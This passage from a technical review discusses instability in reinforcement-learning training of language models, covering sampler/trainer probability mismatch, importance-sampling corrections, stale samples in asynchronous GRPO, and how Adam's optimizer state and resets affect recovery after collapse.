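With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 2.37 for a token with $p = 0.2$ and 1.02 for a token with $p = 0.99$. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on the model's confidence. Extreme ratios are therefore concentrated on low-confidence tokens, even though the programs differ about as much on other tokens.

### Why a small mismatch biases the update

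A run is on-policy when the policy trains only on samples from its current version. Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out in August 2025 that a system with separate programs for sampling and training is never quite on-policy, even if it copies the weights across before every batch.

Mismatched probabilities can bias an update even when two tokens, A and B, are equally good. If the training program gives each a probability of 0.5 and both have an advantage of +1, the pushes towards A and B should cancel. But if the sampling program picks A 51% of the time, the update makes A more likely. With an advantage of −1, the same imbalance makes A less likely. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this part of the update the drift. It moves the trained policy towards the sampling program's probabilities where the expected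 advantage is positive and away from them where it is negative.

### How errors compound over a response

The importance ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If every token's ratio is 1% too high, the ratio of a 1,000-token response is too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Random errors of ±1% mostly cancel, so the log of the response's ratio is typically off by about 0.01 × √1000 = 0.32, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.4.

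Li and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 per token in log-probability in an FP8 sampling program. On long responses the total reached 8.9, a probability ratio of about 7,000. Yet after a correction that removes the drift, the remaining bias in the gradient was no larger than the ordinary noise. A large compounded ratio does not by itself ruin an update, but it is hard to use as a weight. Li and Liu (2025) show that weighting each response by its full ratio removes the bias but lets the variance grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2$ is the average squared error of a token's ratio. At $T = 1{,}000$, errors of 1% give a factor of about 1.1, and errors of 10% give about 21,000.

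Response length matters even without such weights. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. One factor of $T$ comes from adding up the errors at each token. The other arises because the two programs' probabilities for the preceding text differ more as that text grows. Tripling the response length makes the bound nine times as large, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

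### A fixed fault or a growing one

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2025) is a post about four failed GRPO runs. The runs trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason with tools, using 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in each step. Some made one update per batch and others made four. In all of them, the reward rose for a while, then the gradient suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The standard fixes did not help. Because the runs with one update per batch also failed, Liu and colleagues suspected the gap between the two programs rather than the algorithm.

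This is an argument by elimination, and on-policy runs can also collapse for other reasons, such as a noisy reward model. Liu and colleagues have since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures.

*Beyond Precision* challenged the idea that the mismatch is a fixed numerical fault. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one update per batch. Around step 300, the mismatch began to rise along with the gradient, just as accuracy collapsed. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low with the same software and number format. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than BF16, did not prevent the collapse. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that training moves the weights into a region where the model amplifies rounding errors.

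Their remedy is a learning-rate schedule timed by a surge in response length. Average response length tripled within a few steps at around step 110, long before the collapse. They multiply the step at which the surge occurs by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. On the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept the run stable, while 250 steps only delayed the collapse. On an 8-billion-parameter model, whose surge came at step 90, the best interval was 160. The factor of 1.8 is therefore based on only two models, both from one family. A smaller learning rate also slows damage from other causes, such as reward errors, so the schedule's success doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the collapse.

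A more direct test removes the mismatch and changes nothing else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* does this with VeXact, a sampling program that uses the same model code as the training program and fixes the order of every addition, so the two programs' probabilities agree bit for bit. The first comparison used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward 0.534.

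In GRPO, the effect also depends on whether the denominator of the importance ratio uses old probabilities recomputed by the training program or those recorded by the sampling program. Both versions failed with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while the VeXact run held a training reward of about 0.93. Runs with two other random seeds had similar results. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. The ratio in this version compared the training program with itself, so it did not show the mismatch with the sampling program. The usual estimates of KL divergence did not reveal the problem early either, because they barely moved during the first 700 steps.

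With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The denominator was now right, but the optimizer was still improving the training program's version of the policy, and some of the improvement did not carry over to the sampling program's version, which writes the responses. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of the tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that the real objective should be to improve the policy that the sampling program runs.

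The VeXact runs are the strongest evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse. They are compatible with *Beyond Precision*, because a small numerical error could start a process that large updates then amplify, and removing either the error or the large updates would stop it. Li and colleagues measured the numerical error of the FP8 sampling program more finely and found that it stayed almost constant, which supports the idea of a fixed fault. But their runs lasted only 40 steps, used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and were designed to avoid collapse. Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow at around step 300, in a larger model. Whether the numerical error itself grows late in a run is still an open question.

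### Correcting for the mismatch

The simplest correction multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio $k$, which compensates for tokens the sampling program picks too often or too rarely. A few very large ratios can then dominate the update. Yao and colleagues introduced truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio, for instance at 2. IcePop, from Ant Group (2026), drops tokens whose ratio lies outside a fixed interval. Yu and colleagues set a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, which limits the disagreement in the logits equally for confident and unconfident tokens. With $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 2.84 for a token with $p = 0.2$ and 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$.

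They compared these methods on a small mixture-of-experts model, which they trained on school mathematics problems and tested on five benchmarks. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Treatment of the mismatch | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 28.93 |
| No correction | 30.99 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.02 |
| Weight capped at 2 | 31.40 |
| Exact ratio as the weight | 32.48 |
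| IcePop | 34.18 |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.78 |
| Weight capped at 1.13 | 8.88 |

The last row shows that a correction can reduce accuracy more than the mismatch does. A cap of 1.13 affects about as many tokens as the confidence-dependent cap, but most of the weight it removes comes from tokens the model was unsure about. The uncorrected runs all ended above the starting model on average, so this comparison measures lost accuracy, not protection from collapse. The gap between the best two methods is also small, and on several individual benchmarks it is smaller than the variation between runs.

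Results on collapse are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues tried several corrections based on importance ratios, and only the one with a per-token cap prevented collapse. Most of the others kept the run going longer but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run. In the VeXact study, a per-token cap combined with rejecting whole responses came close to matching the run without mismatch. But the study used that run to judge the corrections, and an engineer without such a reference has to choose the thresholds by trial and error.

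Filters for whole responses also have to deal with token ratios compounding when multiplied, so Liu and colleagues use their geometric mean. If every ratio is 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01 at any length, whereas the product rises from 2.7 at 100 tokens to 21,000 at 1,000. However, averaging can hide a single extreme token, which may be why combining token-level and response-level filters worked best.

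### Stale samples in asynchronous training

Long responses leave much of the hardware idle if every machine has to wait for the slowest one. Asynchronous systems avoid this by sampling and training at the same time, but the policy has then changed by the time a response reaches the training program. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a response is being written from the lag added while it waits in the pool of finished responses. In its experiments, admitting older responses slowed early learning.

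Staleness differs from numerical mismatch because the trainer's own updates create it. Li and colleagues separate the two exactly by computing a third probability, that of the training program at the sampling program's older weights:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

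In their 40-step runs, the lag grew about a hundredfold. The lag can also compound, because it biases an update, which moves the policy further from the sampling program's weights and increases the lag in the next batch.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured when this ends in collapse by training Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. They used ordinary GRPO with no correction for staleness, and varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the synchronization interval $S$, which is the number of updates they made before copying the new weights to the sampling program. The table gives the update at which they recorded a collapse. The results were identical for both models.

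| Synchronization interval | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product $S\eta$. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. The time of the collapse follows a different rule:

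$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{c}{\eta}, \qquad c = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

Among the runs that collapsed, the interval $S$ did not affect when collapse occurred, but the evidence for this comes only from the Llama models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same rule with $c = 6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, but Song and colleagues tested it at only one interval.

The agreement looks more exact than the measurements allow. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first synchronized copy of the policy whose reward had dropped, so with an interval of 32 updates they can only record multiples of 32. A run that failed at update 5 would be recorded as 32. They ran most settings only once, although three random seeds gave the same recorded collapse times for the 3-billion-parameter model at the longest interval.

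These two rules matter for judging a repair because a lower learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. With an interval of 16, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ postpones the collapse from update 32 to update 160, and the run can look healthy in between. It stayed stable only at 10⁻⁷. Song and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for about 1,400 updates, at an interval of 32 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, to check that this stability was more than a long delay. None of the four runs collapsed, although the formula predicted collapses between updates 400 and 640. The similarity of successive gradients rose before collapse, but near the stability boundary it rose too late to give much warning.

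The boundary applies to a particular loss, and a different loss can tolerate far more staleness. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* makes 1,024 updates on each large batch of responses. At that interval, the Llama boundary would allow a learning rate of only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, too low for the policy to learn much. With ordinary clipping, more and more of the gradient was clipped away, and the run levelled off at a lower accuracy. With the clipping range widened to between 0 and 5, the run learned quickly and then collapsed.

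The average importance ratio of tokens with a negative advantage stayed close to 1 in the stable runs but fell sharply before collapse, because the policy kept suppressing the same bad responses from a fixed batch. The paper's method, μ-GRPO, discards a response with a negative advantage if any of its tokens has a ratio below a threshold such as 0.0001. Discarding the whole response also removes its later tokens, which were the harmful ones in earlier masking tests. μ-GRPO matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO on four of five models, and training took about two-thirds as long on average.

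Li and colleagues' remedy is to copy the new weights to the sampling program before the importance ratios become unusable. They track the effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$, which estimates what share of the batch still carries information after weighting. If half of the tokens had a ratio of 2 and the other half a ratio of 0, the effective sample size would be one half. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with importance weights, it fell below one half at step 11. At that step, the model's divergence from an on-policy run first exceeded the divergence between two on-policy runs, and by step 30 it was 152 times that baseline.

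Their full method copies the weights whenever the share falls below one half and separately corrects the numerical error. It kept the divergence within about twice the baseline for all 40 steps, but accuracy did not recover as much. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the method reached 31.7%, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training, so low divergence from the on-policy model does not guarantee that the run has learned as much.

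A correction that works for mismatched probabilities can fail on stale samples. Score centering, which subtracts the drift from each update, matched the on-policy accuracy of 46.5% when the sampling program used FP8, but reached only 12.2% when the samples were stale. An engineer who sees large importance ratios therefore needs to know whether they come from mismatch or staleness before choosing a correction.

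### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback by itself does not change the sampling program, its number format, its kernels, the synchronization interval or the learning rate. Suppose a Llama run with an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ collapses at update 320, and the engineer returns to update 160. The product $S\eta$ is still 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, on the unstable side of the boundary. In Song and colleagues' model, collapse depends on how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, so the model predicts another collapse after roughly 160 more updates. Their experiments did not include a rollback, and the prediction remains untested.

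The resumed run may look repaired at first because restarting usually loads the restored weights into both the sampling and training programs, which sets the policy lag to zero. The lag then builds up again. If the system kept its queue of finished responses, some of them come from the abandoned part of the run, and it has to discard them or weight them by the probabilities recorded when they were written. Rounding can also change with the batch size, so a second attempt from the same checkpoint may follow a slightly different path and happen to run longer before collapsing. A stronger test resumes from that checkpoint several times with the original sampling program and several times with one that matches the training program exactly. If only the runs with the original program collapse, the numerical mismatch is the likely cause, and another rollback without changing the software will probably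 fail too.

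## What the Adam optimizer remembers, and what resetting it does

A rollback can also change how a run responds to later gradients. Adam, the usual optimizer in these runs, sizes each update by comparing the new gradient with a record of earlier ones, and that record may come from updates the engineer has just abandoned. Clearing the record removes their influence, but it also removes the averaging that keeps ordinary steps small, so the first step after a reset can be about four times as large as usual.

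### How Adam computes an update

Adam stores two running averages for every weight: $m$, the average of its gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. In a form equivalent to that of Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, each average moves part of the way towards the newest value at every update:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (g_t - m_{t-1})(1-\beta_1), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (g_t^2 - v_{t-1})(1-\beta_2)$$

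Here $g_t$ is the weight's gradient and $t$ counts the updates since training began. Adam then divides $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ to get $\hat m_t$, and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ to get $\hat v_t$. Finally, it changes the weight $\theta$ by the learning rate $\eta$ times an update $u_t$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, u_t, \qquad u_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \kappa}$$

The tiny constant $\kappa$ prevents division by zero. The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. They are usually 0.9 and 0.999, so $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, a variant that keeps the same two averages but also shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

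Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ makes the update independent of the gradient's scale, because doubling every gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator. If a weight's gradient stays constant, $u_t$ is 1 and the weight moves by one learning rate. If the gradient is pure noise, positive and negative values largely cancel in $m$ but not in $v$. The typical size of $u_t$ is then $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$, or about 0.23.

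The divisions by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ are the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so after one gradient they hold only $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$. Without the correction, the first update would have size $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2. Dividing by 0.1 and 0.001 recovers $g$ and $g^2$, which gives an update of size 1. The correction to $m$ fades after about 50 updates and the correction to $v$ after several thousand. Adam uses the counter $t$ only for this correction.

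### A sudden increase in gradient size

The counter rises throughout training, so bias correction has no effect late in a run. If the gradients then grow abruptly, $m$ catches up within tens of updates but $v$ takes thousands, so the updates are too large until $v$ catches up.

Ellis and colleagues calculate the effect for a simplified case in which a weight's gradient has been constant for a long time and then becomes $h$ times as large. After $n$ updates at the new size,

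$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^n + h\,(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + h^2\,(1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

The intended size is 1. The table gives the actual size for $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

| Updates since the jump | Very large jump, β₂ = 0.999 | Tenfold jump, β₂ = 0.999 | Very large jump, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

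The overshoot therefore depends heavily on $\beta_2$. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common setting in pretraining, $v$ adapts almost as fast as $m$, and the largest update is only about 10% above the intended size.

The overshoot also depends on the size of the jump in the gradient, and ordinary jumps are small. When Ellis and colleagues logged PPO runs on Craftax, a survival game, the gradient's overall size rose by an average of about 29% after each new batch of experience. Even if such a rise lasted, the formula would give updates of at most 1.27. In the runs, both the gradient and the updates shrank again within the batch. Large overshoots require rarer events, such as tokens with extreme importance ratios, which can multiply a gradient thousands of times. Capping the gradient's overall size removes most of this danger, though a capped gradient can still be unusually large for particular weights.

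A brief spike also shrinks later updates. Suppose a weight's gradient is 100 times its usual size for one update and then returns to normal. The spike adds $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ to a running average of squared gradients that was 1, so once the spike has faded from $m$, updates are only about 0.30 of their normal size. A thousand updates later they are still at 0.46. A run can look stable after a spike partly because it is taking much smaller steps.

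### Momentum after the learning signal vanishes

The other harm comes from $m$, whose contribution engineers call momentum. If no GRPO group in a batch has any differences in reward and the loss has no other term, the gradient is zero, but Adam still moves the weights. Each update multiplies $m$ by 0.9 and $\sqrt{v}$ by about 0.9995, so each step is about 0.90 times as large as the one before. The steps still to come add up to

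$$\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^{s} \approx 9$$

times the last step. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, derives this result and rounds it to about ten steps of drift after the signal has gone. AdamW's shrinking of the weights continues as well.

The two harms compound if one huge gradient is followed by gradients near zero. The first update moves the weight by 3.2 learning rates, and the drift that follows brings the total to about 32, all in response to a single batch. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ the total is about 6. The collapse in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* roughly fit this pattern, with one very large update at step 20 and then fifty steps of almost no gradient. If that run used Adam with the usual settings, momentum would have extended the damage from step 20 for some time after the reward signal disappeared.

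Yang proposes momentum drift as a plausible contributor to collapse in a system where one 3-billion-parameter model writes formal program specifications and then tries to satisfy them. A verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. If only one attempt in 256 succeeds, about 97% of groups of eight contain no success and provide no gradient. But Adam makes one update from the whole batch, which can contain 64 groups in this system, and at the same success rate only about 13% of such batches would contain no success. Empty batches should have been rarer still in the successful runs, which began from a model that supervised training had already raised from 0.4% to 26.6% on the main benchmark. The drift follows from Adam's equations, but its contribution to the collapses has not been measured, and the evidence about the collapses comes from single runs.

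### The size of the first step after a full reset

A full reset sets $m$, $v$ and the counter to zero. This immediately stops the drift and removes the mismatch between a new gradient and an old $v$. The next update then depends only on the new gradient $g$. Bias correction turns the averages into $g$ and $g^2$, so the update is $g/|g|$, which is +1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, however small.

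A reset therefore amplifies noise. When a weight's gradient is mostly noise, its typical update grows from 0.23 to 1, more than four times as large. Updates to a weight with a consistent gradient stay the same, because they already had size 1. The noisy updates shrink again as the new average takes in more gradients.

| Updates since a full reset | Typical size under pure noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
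| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.26 |
| Long run | 0.23 |

A short warmup offsets this. An engineer can start at about a quarter of the normal learning rate and return to the full rate over about twenty updates. The warmup after the *K2-Horizon* reset in mid-pretraining was much longer, at 1,000 steps. Without a warmup, the largest step of the resumed run is based on a single batch, which is risky if bad batches caused the original problem.

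Partial resets avoid some of these problems. Clearing only $m$ stops the drift. The next update is also smaller than usual, because the new average contains only a tenth of one gradient. But clearing $m$ does not correct an outdated $v$.

Clearing only $v$ has the opposite effect and can make the first update very large. Unless the engineer also restarts the bias correction for $v$, the denominator will be about 32 times too small. Even with the correction restarted, the first update divides an old $m$ by the size of one new gradient. If that gradient is a hundredth of its typical size, the update can exceed 20. A full reset cannot produce such a large update, because its numerator and denominator come from the same gradient.

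Ellis and colleagues propose resetting only the counter and keeping both averages. Apart from the effect of $\kappa$, this multiplies every later update by

$$s(n) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}{1-\beta_1^n}$$

where $n$ counts the updates since the reset. Resetting the counter is therefore the same thing as a temporary change in the learning rate. With the usual coefficients, the factor is 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the twelfth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. These reductions cancel the overshoot after a very large jump almost exactly. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, however, the factor starts at 2.2 and stays above 1 for several updates, so a method that protects a run at one setting enlarges its steps at another.

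The next table compares the options for coefficients of 0.9 and 0.999, assuming that the reset comes just before any jump.

| State set to zero | First update under pure noise | Largest update after a very large jump | Keeps the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Both averages and the counter | 1.00 | 1.0 | No |
| $m$ only | 0.10 | 6.6 | No |
| $v$ only, with its own correction restarted | Erratic, sometimes above 20 | 1.0 | Yes |
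| Counter only | 0.07 | 1.0 | Yes |

### Evidence for full resets on Atari

Most controlled tests of these options come from agents that learn to play video games. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) studied Rainbow, an agent that learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. Its training targets come partly from a frozen copy of its network. Every $K$ steps (8,000 by default), the agent replaces the copy with its current network, which changes all the targets at once. Asadi and colleagues fully reset Adam at each replacement.

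On 12 Atari games with ten random seeds each, resetting improved the median score at every interval tested except $K = 1$, where Adam is reset after every update and so never accumulates an average and uses only the sign of each gradient. The choice of $K$ hardly affected the score without resets, but intermediate values worked best with them, which fits the idea that a cleared optimizer can solve each new problem in fewer steps. Resetting also helped a simpler agent called DQN and worked with two other optimizers, including Rectified Adam, which has a built-in warmup that softens the first steps after each reset. In a larger test on 55 games, Rainbow with resets had higher mean and median scores than standard Rainbow. It used $K = 1{,}000$ while the standard agent used 8,000, but this is a minor concern because $K$ hardly affected the standard agent's score.

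Asadi and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the averages still describe a problem the agent is no longer solving. They measured the cosine similarity between $m$ and the current gradient. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after.

This measurement concerns the direction stored in $m$, yet clearing $m$ alone did not help. Clearing $v$ alone helped considerably, and clearing both helped most, as the two coefficients would lead us to expect. Only 12% of the old $m$ remains after 20 updates, so a wrong direction fades well before the next replacement, which is thousands of steps away. The old $v$ fades much more slowly, with 37% remaining after 1,000 updates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the size of the updates.

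In a control experiment, resetting at random moments with the same average frequency also gave moderate gains, though smaller ones than resetting at each replacement. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on a change of targets. Frequent resets raise the typical step size when gradients are noisy, and a modest increase in effective learning rate could produce some improvement by itself.

### Evidence against full resets on Atari

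Ellis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about full resets. They trained DQN for 40 million frames on ten Atari games, with ten seeds, and tuned the learning rate for each method. The games were chosen to predict the median score over the whole benchmark. Scores are percentages of human performance.

| Reset at each replacement of the frozen copy | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Counter only | 65.7 |
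| None | 28.8 |
| Both averages and the counter | 23.5 |

They also tested PPO, resetting at the start of every new batch. The counter reset beat plain Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. The difference was mostly in the games where the agents did well. At the 75th percentile, the counter reset scored 338% of human performance and plain Adam scored 220%. Full resets did significantly worse than counter resets. On Craftax, with a billion steps of experience and eight seeds, full resets were much worse on every measure.

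PPO's schedule makes this plausible. In these experiments, PPO makes only 16 updates per batch, so a full reset before each batch keeps the optimizer in the noisy early phase. If the gradients were pure noise, the typical step over those 16 updates would be 0.43 instead of 0.23. The full reset did much less damage to DQN, which has about 250 updates between replacements. Ellis and colleagues also attribute the difference to how much time each agent has to rebuild its momentum.

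The PPO results are hard to attribute to the reset alone, though, because the methods ran with different settings. On Atari, plain Adam had a learning rate of 0.00025, while both kinds of reset had 0.002, eight times as much, along with a looser gradient cap and a different $\lambda$ for the advantage estimate. Resetting the counter every 16 updates multiplies the steps by an average of 0.18, so with the higher learning rate they end up about 1.4 times as large as plain Adam's. A full reset has no such reduction, and at 0.002 its steps under pure noise would be about 15 times as large as plain Adam's, which could have ruined the runs by itself. Craftax is the better test because the full reset used the same settings as plain Adam there, and it still failed.

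The counter reset was designed to prevent overshoot after a jump in gradient size, but the same experiments cast doubt on whether that is why it works. The measured jumps were too small to cause much overshoot. Setting $\beta_1$ equal to $\beta_2$ also prevents overshoot, because $u_n$ in the formula above can then never exceed 1. Ellis and colleagues found that this did not improve on ordinary Adam on either benchmark, although the Atari version had only three seeds. The reset more likely helps because, as they also suggest, each one acts as a small learning-rate schedule, with steps that shrink while PPO works through a batch.

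### Why the two studies disagree

Ellis and colleagues investigated the conflict by rerunning DQN on the 12 games from the earlier study. Their scores with full resets roughly matched those of Asadi and colleagues after similar amounts of training, but their plain Adam agent scored much higher than the earlier one. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how well plain Adam performs without resets.

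Several differences could account for the stronger baseline. Ellis and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each method separately, while Asadi and colleagues list a single rate for each pairing of agent and optimizer. The later experiments ran for 40 million frames rather than 120 million, and used the game settings of the original DQN work rather than those of Dopamine, a standard research library. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A cautious reading is that a full reset can compensate for poor tuning of Adam but offers little when Adam is well tuned. Even on the 12 games, the counter reset beat plain Adam on the average of the middle half of the games but trailed it on the median.

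### What carries over to language models

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of an optimizer reset in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ellis and colleagues mention it only as future work, and NVIDIA reset the optimizer and the reference policy together in its long training runs, so those runs don't show the effect of either reset alone. A clean test would continue training several times from one checkpoint, varying only the optimizer state. It would also need a comparison group with a matched change in learning rate, because every kind of reset alters the step size. Three studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence by measuring how much language models benefit from Adam's record of past gradients.

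Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no averages and moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. They also tested each average separately, using RMSProp, which keeps only $v$, and SGD with momentum, which keeps only a running sum of gradients. The table shows mean accuracy on six mathematics and science benchmarks after GRPO training, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

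| Optimizer | Averages kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | $m$ and $v$ | 69.5 | 58.2 | 27.6 |
| SGD | None | 70.0 | 56.8 | 29.6 |
| SGD with momentum | Momentum only | 67.3 | 57.7 | 27.9 |
| RMSProp | $v$ only | 71.1 | 59.0 | 28.4 |

Most of these gaps are small, and two of the six benchmarks are AIME sets of only 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. SGD also performed about as well as AdamW under PPO, where it trained both the policy and the critic, and in a 500-step run on tasks that became harder as the model improved. At least in these settings, a model can learn well without either average. Plain SGD also keeps no averages, so none are lost when an engineer returns to a checkpoint that holds only weights.

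This doesn't make an Adam reset harmless. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW, usually 0.1 instead of $10^{-6}$, because it does not divide by $\sqrt{v}$. It also never takes the full-size step in every weight that AdamW takes after a reset. In reinforcement learning, the step that AdamW takes per unit of gradient varied across weights by a factor of about a thousand. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that $v$ matters less there because the spread of $\sqrt{v}$ was 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning, but the gradients were also much smaller. A full reset discards the differences in $v$ between weights, and the next few hundred updates have to rebuild them.

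They also repeated the cosine measurement at step 50, where the similarity between $m$ and the new gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. On Atari, a value near zero appeared only right after the targets changed, but here it appeared at an ordinary step. It suggests that successive gradients are nearly unrelated, in which case a full reset makes the first step four times too large. The reinforcement learning figure comes from one step of one run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

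Old gradients can still be useful when the similarity between $m$ and the next gradient is near zero. Suppose a consistent signal makes up 5% of each gradient's length and the rest is independent noise. The similarity would then be about 0.01. But averaging 150 such gradients reduces the noise to about 8% of a gradient's length and leaves the signal at 5%, so the average is far more informative than the gradient from any one batch.

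Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, found evidence of this kind of benefit in a simplified problem with one prompt and a fixed set of possible responses. With $\beta_1$ fixed, the expected gain from momentum shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, while the random differences between runs shrink only with its square root. At a hundredth of the learning rate, the gain is a hundredth as large, but the differences are still a tenth as large. A real benefit can therefore be hidden by the variation between runs at the small learning rates used to train language models. The gain persists if $\beta_1$ moves closer to 1 as the learning rate falls. In simulations at the smallest learning rate, the average gain was about 0.05 standard deviations with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and 3.8 with the adjusted value.

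They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO and AdamW, using three seeds per setting. At step 150, validation accuracy averaged 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9 and 46.1% with a $\beta_1$ of $1 - 10^{-9}$. The first two results agree with the finding that ordinary momentum makes little difference. With $\beta_1$ so close to 1, bias correction makes $\hat m_t$ the plain average of every gradient since the start of the run, so gradients from up to 150 steps earlier were still useful.

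A reset would be much more disruptive in such a run. If the gradients were pure noise, averaging 150 of them would give updates of about 0.08, so the first step after a full reset would be about 12 times the usual size. Resetting only the counter would be no safer, because the bias correction would treat the sum of 150 gradients as a single gradient and make the next update about 13 times too large. Momentum drift would also last far longer than ten steps, since 150 updates without a signal would only halve the average. Wang and colleagues did not test resets or train through a collapse, so it is unknown whether the better accuracy comes with a harder recovery.

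The value of a reset also depends on the precision of the stored averages, as Topollai and Choromanska (2026) showed for pre-training in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*. Many systems save memory by storing $m$ and $v$ in 16 bits or fewer. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If $v$ is 1 and the new squared gradient is 3, the average should rise to 1.002, but rounding returns it to 1. They predict that rounding leaves $v$ unchanged in about 95% of updates, and measurements on models of up to 7 billion parameters closely matched their predictions. One update can lower $v$ by at most 0.1%, but rounding to the nearest number in BF16 cancels any decrease smaller than about 0.2%. After a spike in the gradients, $v$ would therefore stay too high indefinitely, and the effective learning rate would be too low until someone reset $v$.

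Their tests on a 100-million-parameter model confirm that resets help for this reason. Lower loss is better.

| Storage of the averages | Loss without resets | Loss with periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.155 | 3.161 |
| BF16 | 3.181 | 3.158 |
| 8-bit | 3.193 | 3.159 |
| 4-bit | 3.199 | 3.166 |

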